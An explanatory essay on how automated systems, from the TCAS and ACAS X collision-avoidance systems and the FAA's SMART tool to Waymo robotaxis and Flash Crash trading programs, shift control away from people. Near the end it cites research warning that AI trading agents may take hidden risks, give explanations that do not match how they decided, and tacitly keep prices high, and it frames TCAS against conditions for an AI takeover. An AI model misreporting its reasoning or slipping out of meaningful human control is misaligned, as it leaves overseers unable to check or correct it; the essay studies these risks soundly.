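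*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *c*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × min *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)

Here *c* is the immediate cost, *P* is the probability that the next situation will be *s′*, and the last term is the cost of the best action, *a′*, in that next situation.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a collision carries a penalty of 10,000 points and an alarm carries a penalty of 10. If the pilots do nothing, the chance of a collision is 0.2 per cent, which gives an expected penalty of 20 points. If they are ordered to climb and do so, the chance falls to 0.01 per cent, and the expected penalty is 11 points, 1 for the remaining risk and 10 for the alarm, so the table entry is to climb. If the chance of a collision without an alarm were only 0.05 per cent, the expected penalty for doing nothing would be 5 points and the system would give no alarm.

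ACAS X doesn't learn during a flight either, because its table is finished before installation. But it is harder to inspect than TCAS. An engineer can read TCAS's 35-second threshold and argue about it, but has to check ACAS X's large table mostly by running it through simulated encounters. Every entry in the table also reflects a judgement about how many needless alarms are worth one avoided collision.

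Europe already accepts ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for airliners. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) lists TCAS version 7.1 and ACAS Xa/Xo as the only systems that meet European requirements. According to the guide, no other member of the ACAS X family was approved for European airspace as of April 2025.

In the United States, pressure to require ACAS X followed the January 2025 collision of a passenger jet and an Army helicopter near Washington. The aircraft collided a few hundred feet above the ground, where TCAS does not tell pilots to climb or descend. The Air Current reports that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, then recommended for the first time that the FAA make ACAS X mandatory. The NTSB also wants helicopters near the busiest airports to carry a version called ACAS Xr, but the technical standard for that version must be finished first.

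According to AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (2026), congressional negotiators were still debating in early June 2026 whether to require either ACAS X or equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast, or both. The Senate had passed the ROTOR Act, which then failed in the House, and the House had passed the ALERT Act. In February, the NTSB (2026) had complained that the ALERT Act as proposed left out many of the board's recommendations. The House Armed Services Committee's *ALERT Act Section by Section* shows that Congress is aware of the problem of competing instructions, since an FAA evaluation of changes to the system's alerts would have to consider whether alerts could overlap or conflict.

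### Safety gains and ignored orders

There is strong evidence that TCAS makes flying safer, though the exact size of the benefit is uncertain. The FAA cites safety studies in which there were less than a tenth as many near mid-air collisions with TCAS as without it. The studies also found that TCAS would itself cause a few near-collisions. These results depend partly on assumptions about how pilots respond. According to a 2024 FAA presentation cited by The Air Current, the risk of mid-air collision has fallen by 90 per cent since the United States made TCAS compulsory, but only part of that fall is credited to TCAS.

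Needless orders have been a problem from the start. In the early 1970s, the FAA and the airlines rejected earlier collision-avoidance systems because they would have set off so many alarms near airports that crews would have stopped believing them. TCAS still issues a significant number of unnecessary orders when an aircraft climbs or descends quickly towards its assigned altitude. The pilots intend to level off 1,000 feet above or below another aircraft, but TCAS projects the aircraft's current path and predicts a collision.

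Pilots have also ignored orders, responded late or gone the wrong way. With an early version of TCAS, they ignored most orders to descend when they were climbing or to climb when they were descending. Guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation mentions reluctance to depart from a controller's clearance and fear of FAA scrutiny afterwards. Other pilots overreacted, sometimes injuring passengers or coming too close to a third aircraft. The FAA says that better software and training have greatly reduced these problems. Needless orders are a safety risk if they lead crews to doubt later ones.

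### Why people could give TCAS the last word

Everyone affected by TCAS wants it to prevent collisions. Neither airline at Überlingen gained from the other's losses or had a reason to build a computer that bargained for the better altitude. Companies whose vehicles compete for road space can gain at each other's expense, so they have a reason to build systems that bargain.

Its authority is also brief and narrow. It begins about half a minute before a possible collision and ends when TCAS announces "clear of conflict", after which the pilots return to the controller's instructions. The FAA says obeying an order should typically take an aircraft no more than 300 to 500 feet from its assigned altitude. Because the task is so small, engineers could test it in millions of simulated encounters, but they still missed the flaw that mattered at Überlingen.

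The pilots' role is a weaker safeguard than it looks. They carry out the order themselves, so they can refuse one that would send them into a mountain. But they have five seconds to start the manoeuvre, and the BFU concluded that a pilot has no better basis for the decision than TCAS provides. At Überlingen, one crew overrode TCAS, which contributed to the collision. Laws that require human oversight of AI usually treat the power to override as a protection, but it protects people only if the person using it has information that the machine lacks. Some Airbus aircraft can now carry out the order on autopilot while the pilots watch.

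TCAS meets four of the five conditions for a takeover within its small domain: a channel, a common aim, competence and authority. It doesn't meet the fifth, because pilots can disobey it or switch off its orders, and regulators can change the rules that give it priority. They are unlikely to do so while it prevents far more collisions than it causes. A system that planned a whole day's air traffic would be harder to overrule safely, because thousands of flights would depend on its earlier decisions and it wouldn't return control to people after half a minute, as TCAS does when it announces "clear of conflict".

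## AI in transport today: the FAA's SMART system and San Francisco's robotaxis

The FAA started using an AI system called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) to plan air traffic around Washington on 21 September 2026, and extended it to the whole country on 10 November. SMART recommends routes and departure times, and people decide whether to use them. The software in robotaxis, or driverless taxis, has far more authority, because it controls steering, braking and when the car enters a junction. It still occasionally sends requests for help to people, and many simultaneous requests caused problems during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025.

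### What SMART plans

Air traffic controllers work minutes ahead to keep aircraft apart. At high altitude, the minimum separation is normally five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Traffic managers work hours or days ahead, trying to prevent more aircraft from heading for an airport or section of airspace than it can handle. SMART is a tool for traffic managers, so it works on a much longer timescale than TCAS, which issues instructions in the last half-minute before a possible collision.

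Suppose storms will cut an airport's capacity to 40 landings an hour, and airlines have scheduled 55 flights to land between 5 and 6 p.m. At 6 p.m., 15 flights will still be waiting, and the last of them will land 22.5 minutes late (15 ÷ 40 of an hour). If nobody has planned for this, the waiting aircraft will circle and burn fuel. A traffic manager who sees the problem at noon can hold some flights at the gate briefly and send others by a different route.

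To make such forecasts, SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volume and the number of controllers on shift. Davis, in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*, describes it as predictive machine learning, not the generative kind behind chatbots. Flying reported in *FAA’s AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September* that officials wanted SMART to predict conditions up to six months ahead.

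The FAA hopes, for example, to close less airspace during storms. NewsChannel 5's *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* reports that the agency closes large rectangular boxes of airspace around bad weather, although storms are irregular and often leave gaps that aircraft could safely fly through. Better forecasts of a storm's movement would let traffic managers keep those gaps open.

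The FAA also wants a single view of the national airspace. The U.S. Department of Transportation said in *MODERN SKIES* (2026), its announcement of the contract, that staff had to piece together information on weather and airport capacity from numerous screens and spreadsheets. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said in OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) that none of the agency's facilities had a unified view of the whole airspace.

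Air Space Intelligence (ASI), a company based in Boston, is building SMART. Reuters' *US FAA taps ASI for software overhaul to improve flight schedules* (2026) gives the contract's value as $875 million over 12 years. That sum pays for Flow Management Data and Services, a larger system that includes SMART and will replace the decades-old software at the FAA's national Command Center. News reports often quote the full $875 million as the price of SMART alone.

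### Who approves a recommendation

AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* reports that FAA specialists in Washington study SMART's output and forward recommendations to the Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia. The Command Center sends them to individual air traffic facilities, where local managers decide whether to carry them out. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart, so a bad plan should cause delays or a heavier workload before it causes danger.

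ASI's chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, relies on this chain to answer critics. "The machine never makes a decision," he said in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*. He compared SMART to a chess tool that lets traffic managers see four or five moves ahead, and suggested that much of the scepticism came from people who had not seen the software. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy also said at the launch that a human would always manage American airspace.

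Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman whose Virginia district includes Reagan National Airport, objected that the FAA "should not use my constituents as guinea pigs". In early October, Graham (2026) reported in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* that a conversation with Bedford had eased some of Beyer's worries. A week later, Beyer still helped lead a letter from more than two dozen House Democrats asking the FAA to pause SMART. FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace* quotes their complaint that some frontline staff had heard about the launch only days beforehand, or not at all. On 13 October, most Democrats on the House transportation committee asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to investigate. They worried that SMART might interfere with controllers' judgement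 or "hallucinate safety-critical information".

If SMART only makes predictions, forecasting errors such as putting a storm in the wrong place or underestimating a queue are probably a more relevant worry than hallucination, which usually refers to chatbots inventing facts. The concern about staff is harder to dismiss. The National Air Traffic Controllers Association, the controllers' union, said in TPR's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) that it had taken no part in designing, testing or introducing SMART and so could not judge its effect on controllers.

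The FAA then moved faster than it had suggested it would. "We slow roll this," Duffy had said of the expansion, according to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*, and he expected gradual improvement by the following summer. The lawmakers had asked about a planned 90-day evaluation, which would have run until 20 December if counted from the launch. The FAA extended SMART to all 22 of its high-altitude control centres on day 50. Officials told NewsNation that testing, training and assessments had come first, but the FAA did not answer the lawmakers' questions about them when it announced the extension.

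### Automation bias

The power to reject recommendations gives a person control only to the extent that they would notice bad ones. People who work with a reliable automated aid tend to trust it instead of checking for themselves, which psychologists call automation bias. As a result, they miss problems that the aid does not flag (errors of omission) and follow the aid when it is wrong (errors of commission).

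Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both kinds of error in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, an experiment with 80 students published in 1999. The students did a simulated flying task that included watching a set of gauges. Half of them had a computer aid that announced when a gauge needed attention and recommended what to do. The gauges were always accurate, and the aid was usually right. When the aid failed to announce a problem, students using it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without an aid. When the aid recommended the wrong action, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although the gauges contradicted it.

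Suppose SMART makes 1,000 recommendations and 20 of them are bad. A perfect reviewer would accept 98 per cent, and a reviewer who approved everything without looking would accept 100 per cent. A high acceptance rate is therefore almost no evidence of whether anyone is checking. A better measure is how many of the 20 bad recommendations the reviewer approves. A reviewer who erred as often as the students would approve 13 of them.

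The FAA has at least three levels of review, which should help, but they aren't independent, because a manager in Atlanta knows that specialists in Washington have already approved the plan. If the levels were independent and each let through 65 per cent of the bad recommendations, only five or six of the 20 would pass all three (0.65 × 0.65 × 0.65 × 20). In a follow-up study in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and two colleagues found that pairs of people made both kinds of error as often as people working alone. Training people about automation bias did reduce errors of commission, which makes the complaints about training for SMART more serious.

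The problem may be smaller for the FAA than these experiments suggest. Traffic managers are professionals who are accountable for the result, and they usually have much longer to think than a pilot responding to TCAS. They may also have information that SMART lacks, such as that a particular crew of controllers is already struggling, so their power to say no is more useful than it was for the pilots at Überlingen.

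The results the FAA has released are not enough to settle the question. In its first seven weeks, SMART helped reroute 180 flights, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. That is fewer than four flights a day, whereas Boston 25 News' *FAA says new SMART system was not cause of nationwide ground stop* cites a count of 25,586 flights on a single Monday in November. SMART had therefore changed very little of the country's air traffic by the time the FAA extended it. The figures also omit how many recommendations local managers rejected and whether those were the bad ones. An auditor could find out by inserting known errors into the system during training and counting how many reach the last step.

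SMART could also shift authority over schedules from the airlines to the FAA. Airlines now largely choose their own schedules, and Bedford told a Senate hearing that the FAA needed to manage this instead of letting airlines "simply schedule however they want". The FAA's fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes a shared view that helps the FAA and the airlines agree on routes and departure times. An airline that wanted a different departure time would then have to argue against a forecast that everyone else was using.

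### The ground stop of 13 November

Three days after the nationwide extension, the FAA halted departures across the United States. Radar and communications had become unreliable at 17 of the 22 high-altitude centres, starting at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 13 November. Traffic did not resume until 8:15 p.m. (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). The halt was the longest nationwide stop since the attacks of September 2001, and CNN reported that the delays and cancellations affected more than a million people.

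The timing made SMART an obvious possible cause of the stop. ASI denied that SMART, any of its other products or its connections to the FAA's systems had caused it, and the FAA also ruled out SMART. Both had an interest in saying so, but the investigation has since found a different cause.

FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports the preliminary findings that Bedford gave Congress on 1 December. A technician from L3Harris, the contractor that runs the FAA's telecommunications network, had tried and failed in October to install a new router (a device that passes data between networks) in El Dorado, Arkansas. The technician tried again on 13 November without knowing that the main fibre-optic line had a fault, which prevented the router from configuring itself. He forced the installation through, which set off what Bedford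 called a "firestorm" of signals on a backup copper line. The signals spread through the network to the control centres.

L3Harris, the contractor, puts less weight on its installation work than the FAA does. It blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent change from copper to fibre, and has asked the manufacturer to modify its software. Both accounts describe a flood of messages that overwhelmed the network. The Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026) adds that another new router, in Texas, had also malfunctioned, and that the trouble affected both primary and backup lines.

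This failure did not require AI. Routers routinely exchange messages without human involvement, and in this case those messages caused the damage. The routers had no common aim and took no authority from anyone, but people could not use the system normally for almost five hours. After the stop, the FAA switched off a suspect function on about 60 other routers because the same fault might have been present in each.

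SMART creates a similar dependence at the level of planning. When each centre works from its own screens and spreadsheets, a bad forecast in Denver need not affect Miami. Once all 22 centres use the same forecast, a mistake in it can affect all of them at the same time. ASI also makes Flyways AI, a tool that flight dispatchers at Alaska Airlines and other carriers already use. If the two products share a forecasting model, an airline and the FAA could check their plans against each other and miss an error that both plans contain.

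For now, the FAA could switch SMART off and plan as it did in the summer of 2026. This will become harder if staff lose practice at planning without it, or if the FAA relies on SMART's forecasts to schedule more flights than the older methods can handle. Neither has happened yet. The ground stop shows that the FAA can regain control in an emergency by keeping aircraft on the ground, where they are safe, whereas cars on a city street have no equivalent place to wait.

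### Waymo's cars at dark traffic signals

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation contributed to a power cut that affected about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, roughly a third of the total. Traffic signals went dark. Robotaxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes, and other drivers had to drive round them. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

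Waymo had programmed the cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where every vehicle halts and drivers then take turns. In an account published three days after the power cut, the company said that a car might also request confirmation from remote staff before crossing. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small. The precaution is sensible for a single car, because a signal that looks dark to a camera may be working but hidden by glare, and an error could put the car in front of cross traffic.

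Waymo's remote staff don't normally drive the cars. They answer questions and suggest what to do, but the onboard software decides how to drive. The FAA has the opposite arrangement, with software advising the people who make the decisions. Waymo's staff still had some authority at the dark junctions, because a car waiting for their confirmation would not move without it.

Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that Saturday, a count that excludes the cars that got stuck. It acknowledged that a spike in requests for confirmation had led to a backlog, and that the delays had added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

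A backlog like this can form quickly. In each minute, it grows by

new requests − requests answered

In an invented example, 20 people are on duty and each needs 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 requests a minute. On a normal evening, 10 requests arrive each minute and hardly any cars wait. During a power cut, 60 arrive each minute. The staff work as fast as before, but the backlog grows by 20 cars a minute and reaches 300 after a quarter of an hour. A car that joins the queue then will wait seven and a half minutes at the junction.

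Waymo told Senator Ed Markey in a February 2026 letter that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of roughly 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. The assistants can keep up when cars need help at different times for unrelated reasons, but a power cut can overwhelm them because many cars need help at once.

Waymo chose to reduce its cars' need for human confirmation rather than hire enough people for the worst day, most of whom would have had nothing to do on every other day. It began sending the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It also revised its emergency procedures and its training for firefighters and police.

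This is delegation for a good reason, and it may well make the streets safer during the next power cut. It also moves a decision from people to software because people were too slow, the kind of step expected in a gradual loss of control. The new arrangement depends on accurate information. If Waymo's systems wrongly reported a power cut in a district where the signals were working, the cars there would lack one check that might have caught the mistake, though they would still have their cameras and other safeguards.

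### Identical cars

Other fleets have stopped together. In June 2022, nearly 60 cars belonging to Cruise, a rival robotaxi company that has since closed, stalled in San Francisco after losing contact with the company's servers. On 31 March 2026, cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, stopped in traffic in Wuhan, leaving some passengers stranded on fast roads. The press reported that 100 or more cars stopped, and the police gave a system failure as the preliminary cause. Wuhan had no citywide power cut, so this failure resembles Cruise's more than Waymo's, in which the cars and their software were working largely as designed.

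Average failure rates do not reflect this danger. In a fleet of 100 cars that each have a 1 per cent chance of stalling in a given hour, an average of one car stalls per hour. If the cars fail independently, the chance that ten or more will stall in the same hour is less than one in ten million. If they instead stall only when a shared server fails, and the server has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given hour, the average is still one car per hour, but all 100 cars stall together in one hour out of every 100, on average, and none stall in the other 99. A tow truck can deal with one stalled car, but 100 stalled at once can block the roads that tow trucks need.

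Human drivers also share weaknesses, and many handle dark traffic signals badly. But they don't all wait for permission from the same office, and some are more cautious than others, so some will keep moving when others hesitate. Cars running identical software lack that variety, but a company can correct a mistake in all of them with one update.

These failures could happen without the cars communicating with one another. Waymo's cars all sent their requests to the same group of people, and Cruise's all depended on the same servers. Hammond and colleagues point out that a common cause can coordinate agents without messages, and this applies to failures as much as to plans. A regulator who looked only for contact between the cars would have missed the risk.

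Having several robotaxi companies in a city would limit the damage from a fault in one company's software, but it would help less if they all relied on the same outside service. In August 2023, about ten Cruise cars blocked streets in San Francisco's North Beach district, and the company blamed a mobile phone network overloaded by a music festival several miles away. A rival's cars could have run different software and still needed that network to call for help.

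## Trading programs and the Flash Crash of 2010

In the Flash Crash, on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5 to 6 per cent in a few minutes and then regained most of the loss almost as quickly. No news explained either movement. Trading programs did much of the buying and selling. The programs belonged to competing firms and had no common aim, unlike the robotaxis that stalled together in San Francisco.

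### The order book

The fall began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares. The E-mini trades only on the electronic platform of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). One contract was worth about $50,000 at the time, according to Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues in *The Flash Crash*, a study of every E-mini trade on that day and the previous three.

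The exchange's computer keeps an order book, a list of offers to buy or sell that nobody has yet accepted. Suppose buyers want 200 contracts at 1,100 and 300 at 1,099.75, the next price down. A fund that sells 400 contracts at once uses up all the offers at 1,100 and some of those at 1,099.75, so the price falls by a quarter of a point. If buyers wanted only 10 contracts at each price, the same sale would use up the offers at 40 prices in a row and push the price down by almost ten points.

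Market makers keep the order book full by buying from people who want to sell now and selling, at a slightly higher price, to people who want to buy a little later. They lose money on whatever they are holding when the price falls, so they hold little and sell it quickly. Nobody in the E-mini market had a duty to keep buying. Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 especially active accounts of this general kind among more than 15,000, and called them high-frequency traders. Those 16 took part in about a third of all trading.

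The order book is also how trading programs affect one another. CME publishes completed trades and the quantities available at the ten best buy prices and ten best sell prices, without the traders' names. When one program's order changes the book, others can respond within milliseconds. People cannot read the record fast enough to object, though investigators can examine it afterwards.

### The afternoon of 6 May

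Two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for shares and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) for futures, reconstructed the crash in a joint staff report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces most of its summary. By 2:30 p.m. Eastern time, fears about Greek government debt had already pushed the Dow Jones index down about 2.5 per cent, and offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion.

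At 2:32, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It used a program that aimed to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time, and the sale took 20 minutes. The company had once made another sale of this size using a mixture of manual orders and programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

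High-frequency traders were probably among the first buyers, and they built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce it, and the price fell by roughly 3 per cent. Other traders bought the cheaper E-minis and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

From 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, the high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but ended with only about 200 more than they started with. The regulators called this a "hot-potato" effect. The price dropped another 1.7 per cent in those 15 seconds. By then, offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level.

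At 2:45:28, CME's computer paused trading for five seconds. People and programs could still place, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through until a short auction had set a new opening price. After the pause, the price steadied and then rose, while the fund's program kept selling until about 2:51.

Conditions in the stock market then got worse. Many firms had built their trading systems to stop if prices moved too far, so that staff could check whether the data were wrong or the firm was taking too much risk. These systems stopped at about the same time. Some firms went back to trading by hand, but trading volume had risen almost tenfold and their staff could keep up with only some of the shares.

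Sell orders then reached "stub quotes", placeholder prices that market makers post far from the real price because they are required to quote one. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, and were back at $39.51 by 2:50, as Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) recount in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*. Other shares briefly traded at $100,000. But more than 98 per cent of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 changed hands within 10 per cent of their 2:40 price. That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at least 60 per cent away from the 2:40 price.

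### A feedback loop in numbers

The fund's program used trading volume as a measure of how much the market could absorb. But volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth, and the program responded to that rise by selling faster.

To see how this works, suppose that all other business comes to a steady 10,000 contracts a minute, and that each contract the fund sells changes hands *m* times within the minute, counting the fund's own sale. Then

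volume this minute = 10,000 + *m* × the fund's sales this minute

the fund's sales next minute = 0.09 × volume this minute

If the fund starts after a minute with a volume of 10,000, it first sells 900 contracts. What happens next depends on *m*:

| Times each contract changes hands | Minute 1 | Minute 2 | Minute 3 | Minute 4 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 981 | 988 | 989 | 989 |
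| 6 | 900 | 1,386 | 1,648 | 1,790 | 1,957 |
| 12 | 900 | 1,872 | 2,922 | 4,056 | no limit |

All three rows assume the same number of people who want to own the contracts. When each contract goes straight to someone who keeps it, the fund's sales settle at just under 1,000 a minute. If each contract changes hands six times, sales settle at about twice that rate. If contracts change hands more than 11 times, each sale generates enough volume to trigger more than one further sale (for 12 times, 0.09 × 12 = 1.08), and the fund's selling accelerates until it runs out of contracts.

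Either program in this loop would look harmless if tested alone, because the fund's program keeps to a modest share of the market and the resellers keep their holdings small.

The loop explains the speed of the selling better than it explains the fall in price. The real program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause. It then sold the other 40,000 in about six minutes, more than twice as fast, while the price was rising. The market could absorb rapid selling once buyers had come back, so any explanation of the crash also has to account for why they left.

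### Disputed causes

When the joint report came out, CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton said there was "no one culprit" (*Crash Cart*, 2010). Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors reducing their holdings sold about 30,000 more E-minis than investors adding to theirs bought. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders and market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts during the four days they studied. Other traders therefore had to buy most of the extra contracts, and much of the excess went to traders who were selling shares at the same time.

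Kirilenko and colleagues also tested whether the high-frequency traders had behaved unusually. For each second, they compared the change in these traders' holdings with the price changes in that second and the 20 before it. The pattern during the fall was statistically much the same as on the three previous days, whereas the slower market makers' pattern changed. The 16 high-frequency accounts were trading much as usual, in a market where someone needed to hold far more than they ever did.

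High-frequency traders can still do harm. On the three ordinary days, they accounted for about 34 per cent of purchases made by accepting a waiting offer. Their share was 58 per cent just before the price rose and 15 per cent just after. They were taking the last offers at the lower price before slower traders could withdraw them, which makes it more expensive for those traders to stay in the market. In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders had not caused the crash but had contributed to it by demanding to trade ahead of others.

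Another explanation is that the links between markets broke down. Traders who buy where something is cheap and sell where it is expensive normally keep prices in line and let a seller in one market reach buyers in all of them. Menkveld and Yueshen, in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, found evidence that this trading broke down, leaving the fund dependent on buyers in its own market. According to an account of the work in INSEAD Knowledge, the shares whose prices first diverged between exchanges were also the first to crash.

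In 2015, American authorities accused a new suspect, the London-based trader Navinder Singh Sarao, of spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel so that others will misjudge supply and demand. Sarao's sell orders gave false information to every program that read the order book. His software kept four to six very large sell orders a few steps above the current price and moved them whenever the price came close. On 6 May 2010 it changed its orders more than 81,000 times, and only 81 contracts traded. The orders made up between 20 and 29 per cent of the sell side of the order book, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016).

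Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and fraud, and admitted in the CFTC's case that he had contributed to an extreme imbalance in the order book. A court ordered him to pay more than $38 million. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, after the government praised his help in catching other cheats (Los Angeles Times, *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing*). He had already spent four months in jail.

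Sarao's guilt does not settle what caused the crash. His software cancelled its orders at 2:40 Eastern time, about a minute before the steepest part of the fall began. Aldrich and colleagues examined E-mini orders to the thousandth of a second, including those that never led to a trade, and found almost no relationship between orders as far from the current price as Sarao's and what the price did next. They think it highly unlikely that he caused the crash, and they consider the fund's sale, at a time when traders were already nervous, enough to explain it. They concede that they can't rule out programs that were checking for the sort of imbalance he created. Nobody outside the trading firms has seen how the programs used that day worked.

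### Why the stop had to be automatic

CME's chairman, Terrence Duffy (2010), told a Senate hearing that near the end of the fall the E-mini lost 12.75 points, or about 1.2 per cent, in roughly half a second. A human supervisor would hardly have noticed the drop before it was over. CME had therefore set its computer to pause trading whenever a chain of automatic orders threatened to move the price more than six points.

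The pause lasted five seconds, the time TCAS allows a pilot just to begin a manoeuvre. That was too short for much human deliberation, though people who had watched the price fall for several minutes could have sent orders they already had in mind. The pause mainly gave programs time to recalculate, so one automatic system was restraining others under a rule people had written in advance.

Aldrich and colleagues are not sure the pause caused the recovery. During the crash, reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 arrived later and later. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports were labelled late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have returned because they could again tell old prices from new ones. Aldrich and colleagues call this idea preliminary, and the regulators did not think delayed data were the main cause of the crash.

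If the pause did help, it was because it stopped everyone from trading the E-mini and gave buyers a chance to return. In the stock market, each firm's safeguard withdrew only that firm, so trading continued and the remaining sellers' orders were filled at stub quotes. Waymo's checks at junctions where the traffic lights were out caused similar trouble when many cars made them at once.

### The record of circuit breakers

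After the crash, the SEC and the exchanges introduced circuit breakers for individual shares. From June 2010, if the price of a large company's shares moved 10 per cent within five minutes, every American exchange stopped trading them for five minutes. CME's Velocity Logic safeguard typically pauses a contract for two to ten seconds when its price moves too fast, according to the trading company Topstep.

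The exchanges already had market-wide circuit breakers, but the Flash Crash did not trigger them. Regulators approved lower thresholds in 2012. According to JD Supra, a fall of 7 per cent in the S&P 500 now halts trading for 15 minutes, unless it comes at or after 3:25 p.m., and there are further thresholds at 13 and 20 per cent. The fall of 6 May 2010 would have crossed the first threshold. A 15-minute halt starting at 2:45 p.m. would have ended at about the time most prices had recovered, and might have prevented the one-cent trades in between.

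The new rules faced their first major test in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread. Trading stopped on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March, the first market-wide halts in more than 22 years (Law360, *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions*). The World Federation of Exchanges found that, on average, selling pressure eased and share prices stabilised after trading resumed. The federation represents the companies that operate the halts, but Optiver, a trading firm, also thinks they worked well (*Market-wide circuit breakers*). It sees a gap outside normal trading hours, when American futures and share markets do not follow coordinated rules.

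A trading halt can't create buyers when investors have a lasting reason to sell. South Korea's main share index, the KOSPI, fell more than 8 per cent on 28 July 2026, amid tension in the Middle East and worries about American interest rates, and trading stopped for 20 minutes. The next day the index fell another 8 per cent as investors questioned technology companies' spending on AI, and trading stopped again (The Korea Times, *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall*, 2026). The index closed 7.57 per cent down on 15 October despite another halt.

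South Korea's exchange can also suspend program trading while ordinary trading continues, a measure called a sidecar. It did so on the morning of 28 July, before the full halt, Xinhua reported in *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). Prices kept falling, which suggests the programs were not the main source of the selling that day. Thailand's exchange went further after an 8 per cent fall on 4 March 2026, asking brokers to keep automated trading programs off from the reopening until the close, according to the Thai news site MGR Online (2026).

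These measures show that people can still regain control of a market from trading programs, at least for an afternoon. Running a market without the programs for longer would be harder. The American firms that returned to manual trading in 2010 could cover only part of the market, and an exchange that kept programs out for weeks would probably have fewer buyers and sellers at any moment and larger price movements.

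### AI agents and herding

The program that sold the 75,000 E-minis followed a simple rule. An AI agent would more likely receive a goal, such as selling the contracts by the end of the day at a good price, and choose its own method. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes setting a goal from choosing how to reach it. The user sets the goal, but the agent chooses the method and can change it as conditions change.

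That flexibility could have helped in 2010. A reasonably capable agent would have noticed that the price had collapsed and stopped selling, whereas the fund's program ignored the price. But neither the fund nor the exchange would have known beforehand what the agent would do. Reed and colleagues warn that an agent may tolerate more or less risk than the firm using it, in ways that are hard to detect, and that its explanation of a decision may not match how it made the decision. They conclude that checking a firm's conduct after the event, as financial supervisors often do, becomes an ineffective way to manage risk.

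Britain's financial regulator raises a related concern in its Mills Review (2026), which Reed and colleagues quote: regulators may be unable to identify a person responsible for an AI system's decisions, or that person may be unable to exercise "meaningful human control". The review is about retail finance, where an agent might move a customer's savings. The problem could matter more on an exchange, where a trade binds both sides immediately and a manager may learn of it only after prices have moved.

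Herding, in which many traders buy or sell the same thing at the same time, is a separate danger that requires no messages between them. Reed and colleagues describe a supply chain in which large cloud companies offer ready-made AI systems that other firms adapt for their own use. Agents at rival banks could therefore share a model and react similarly to the same news. Such similarity might also help agents that set shop prices keep them high together.

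A small calculation gives an idea of how much similarity matters. Suppose 10,000 agents each either buy or sell one contract, with equal chances. If *r* is the correlation between any two agents' choices, the typical gap between purchases and sales (the standard deviation) is

√(10,000 × (1 + 9,999 × *r*))

If the agents choose independently, *r* is 0 and the gap is about 100 contracts, which market makers can easily absorb. The gap grows to 10,000 if all of them make the same choice and *r* is 1, well above the 6,000 contracts that the E-mini's high-frequency traders and market makers were willing to hold. Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be almost impossible to detect in any pair of agents, raises the gap tenfold to about 1,000.

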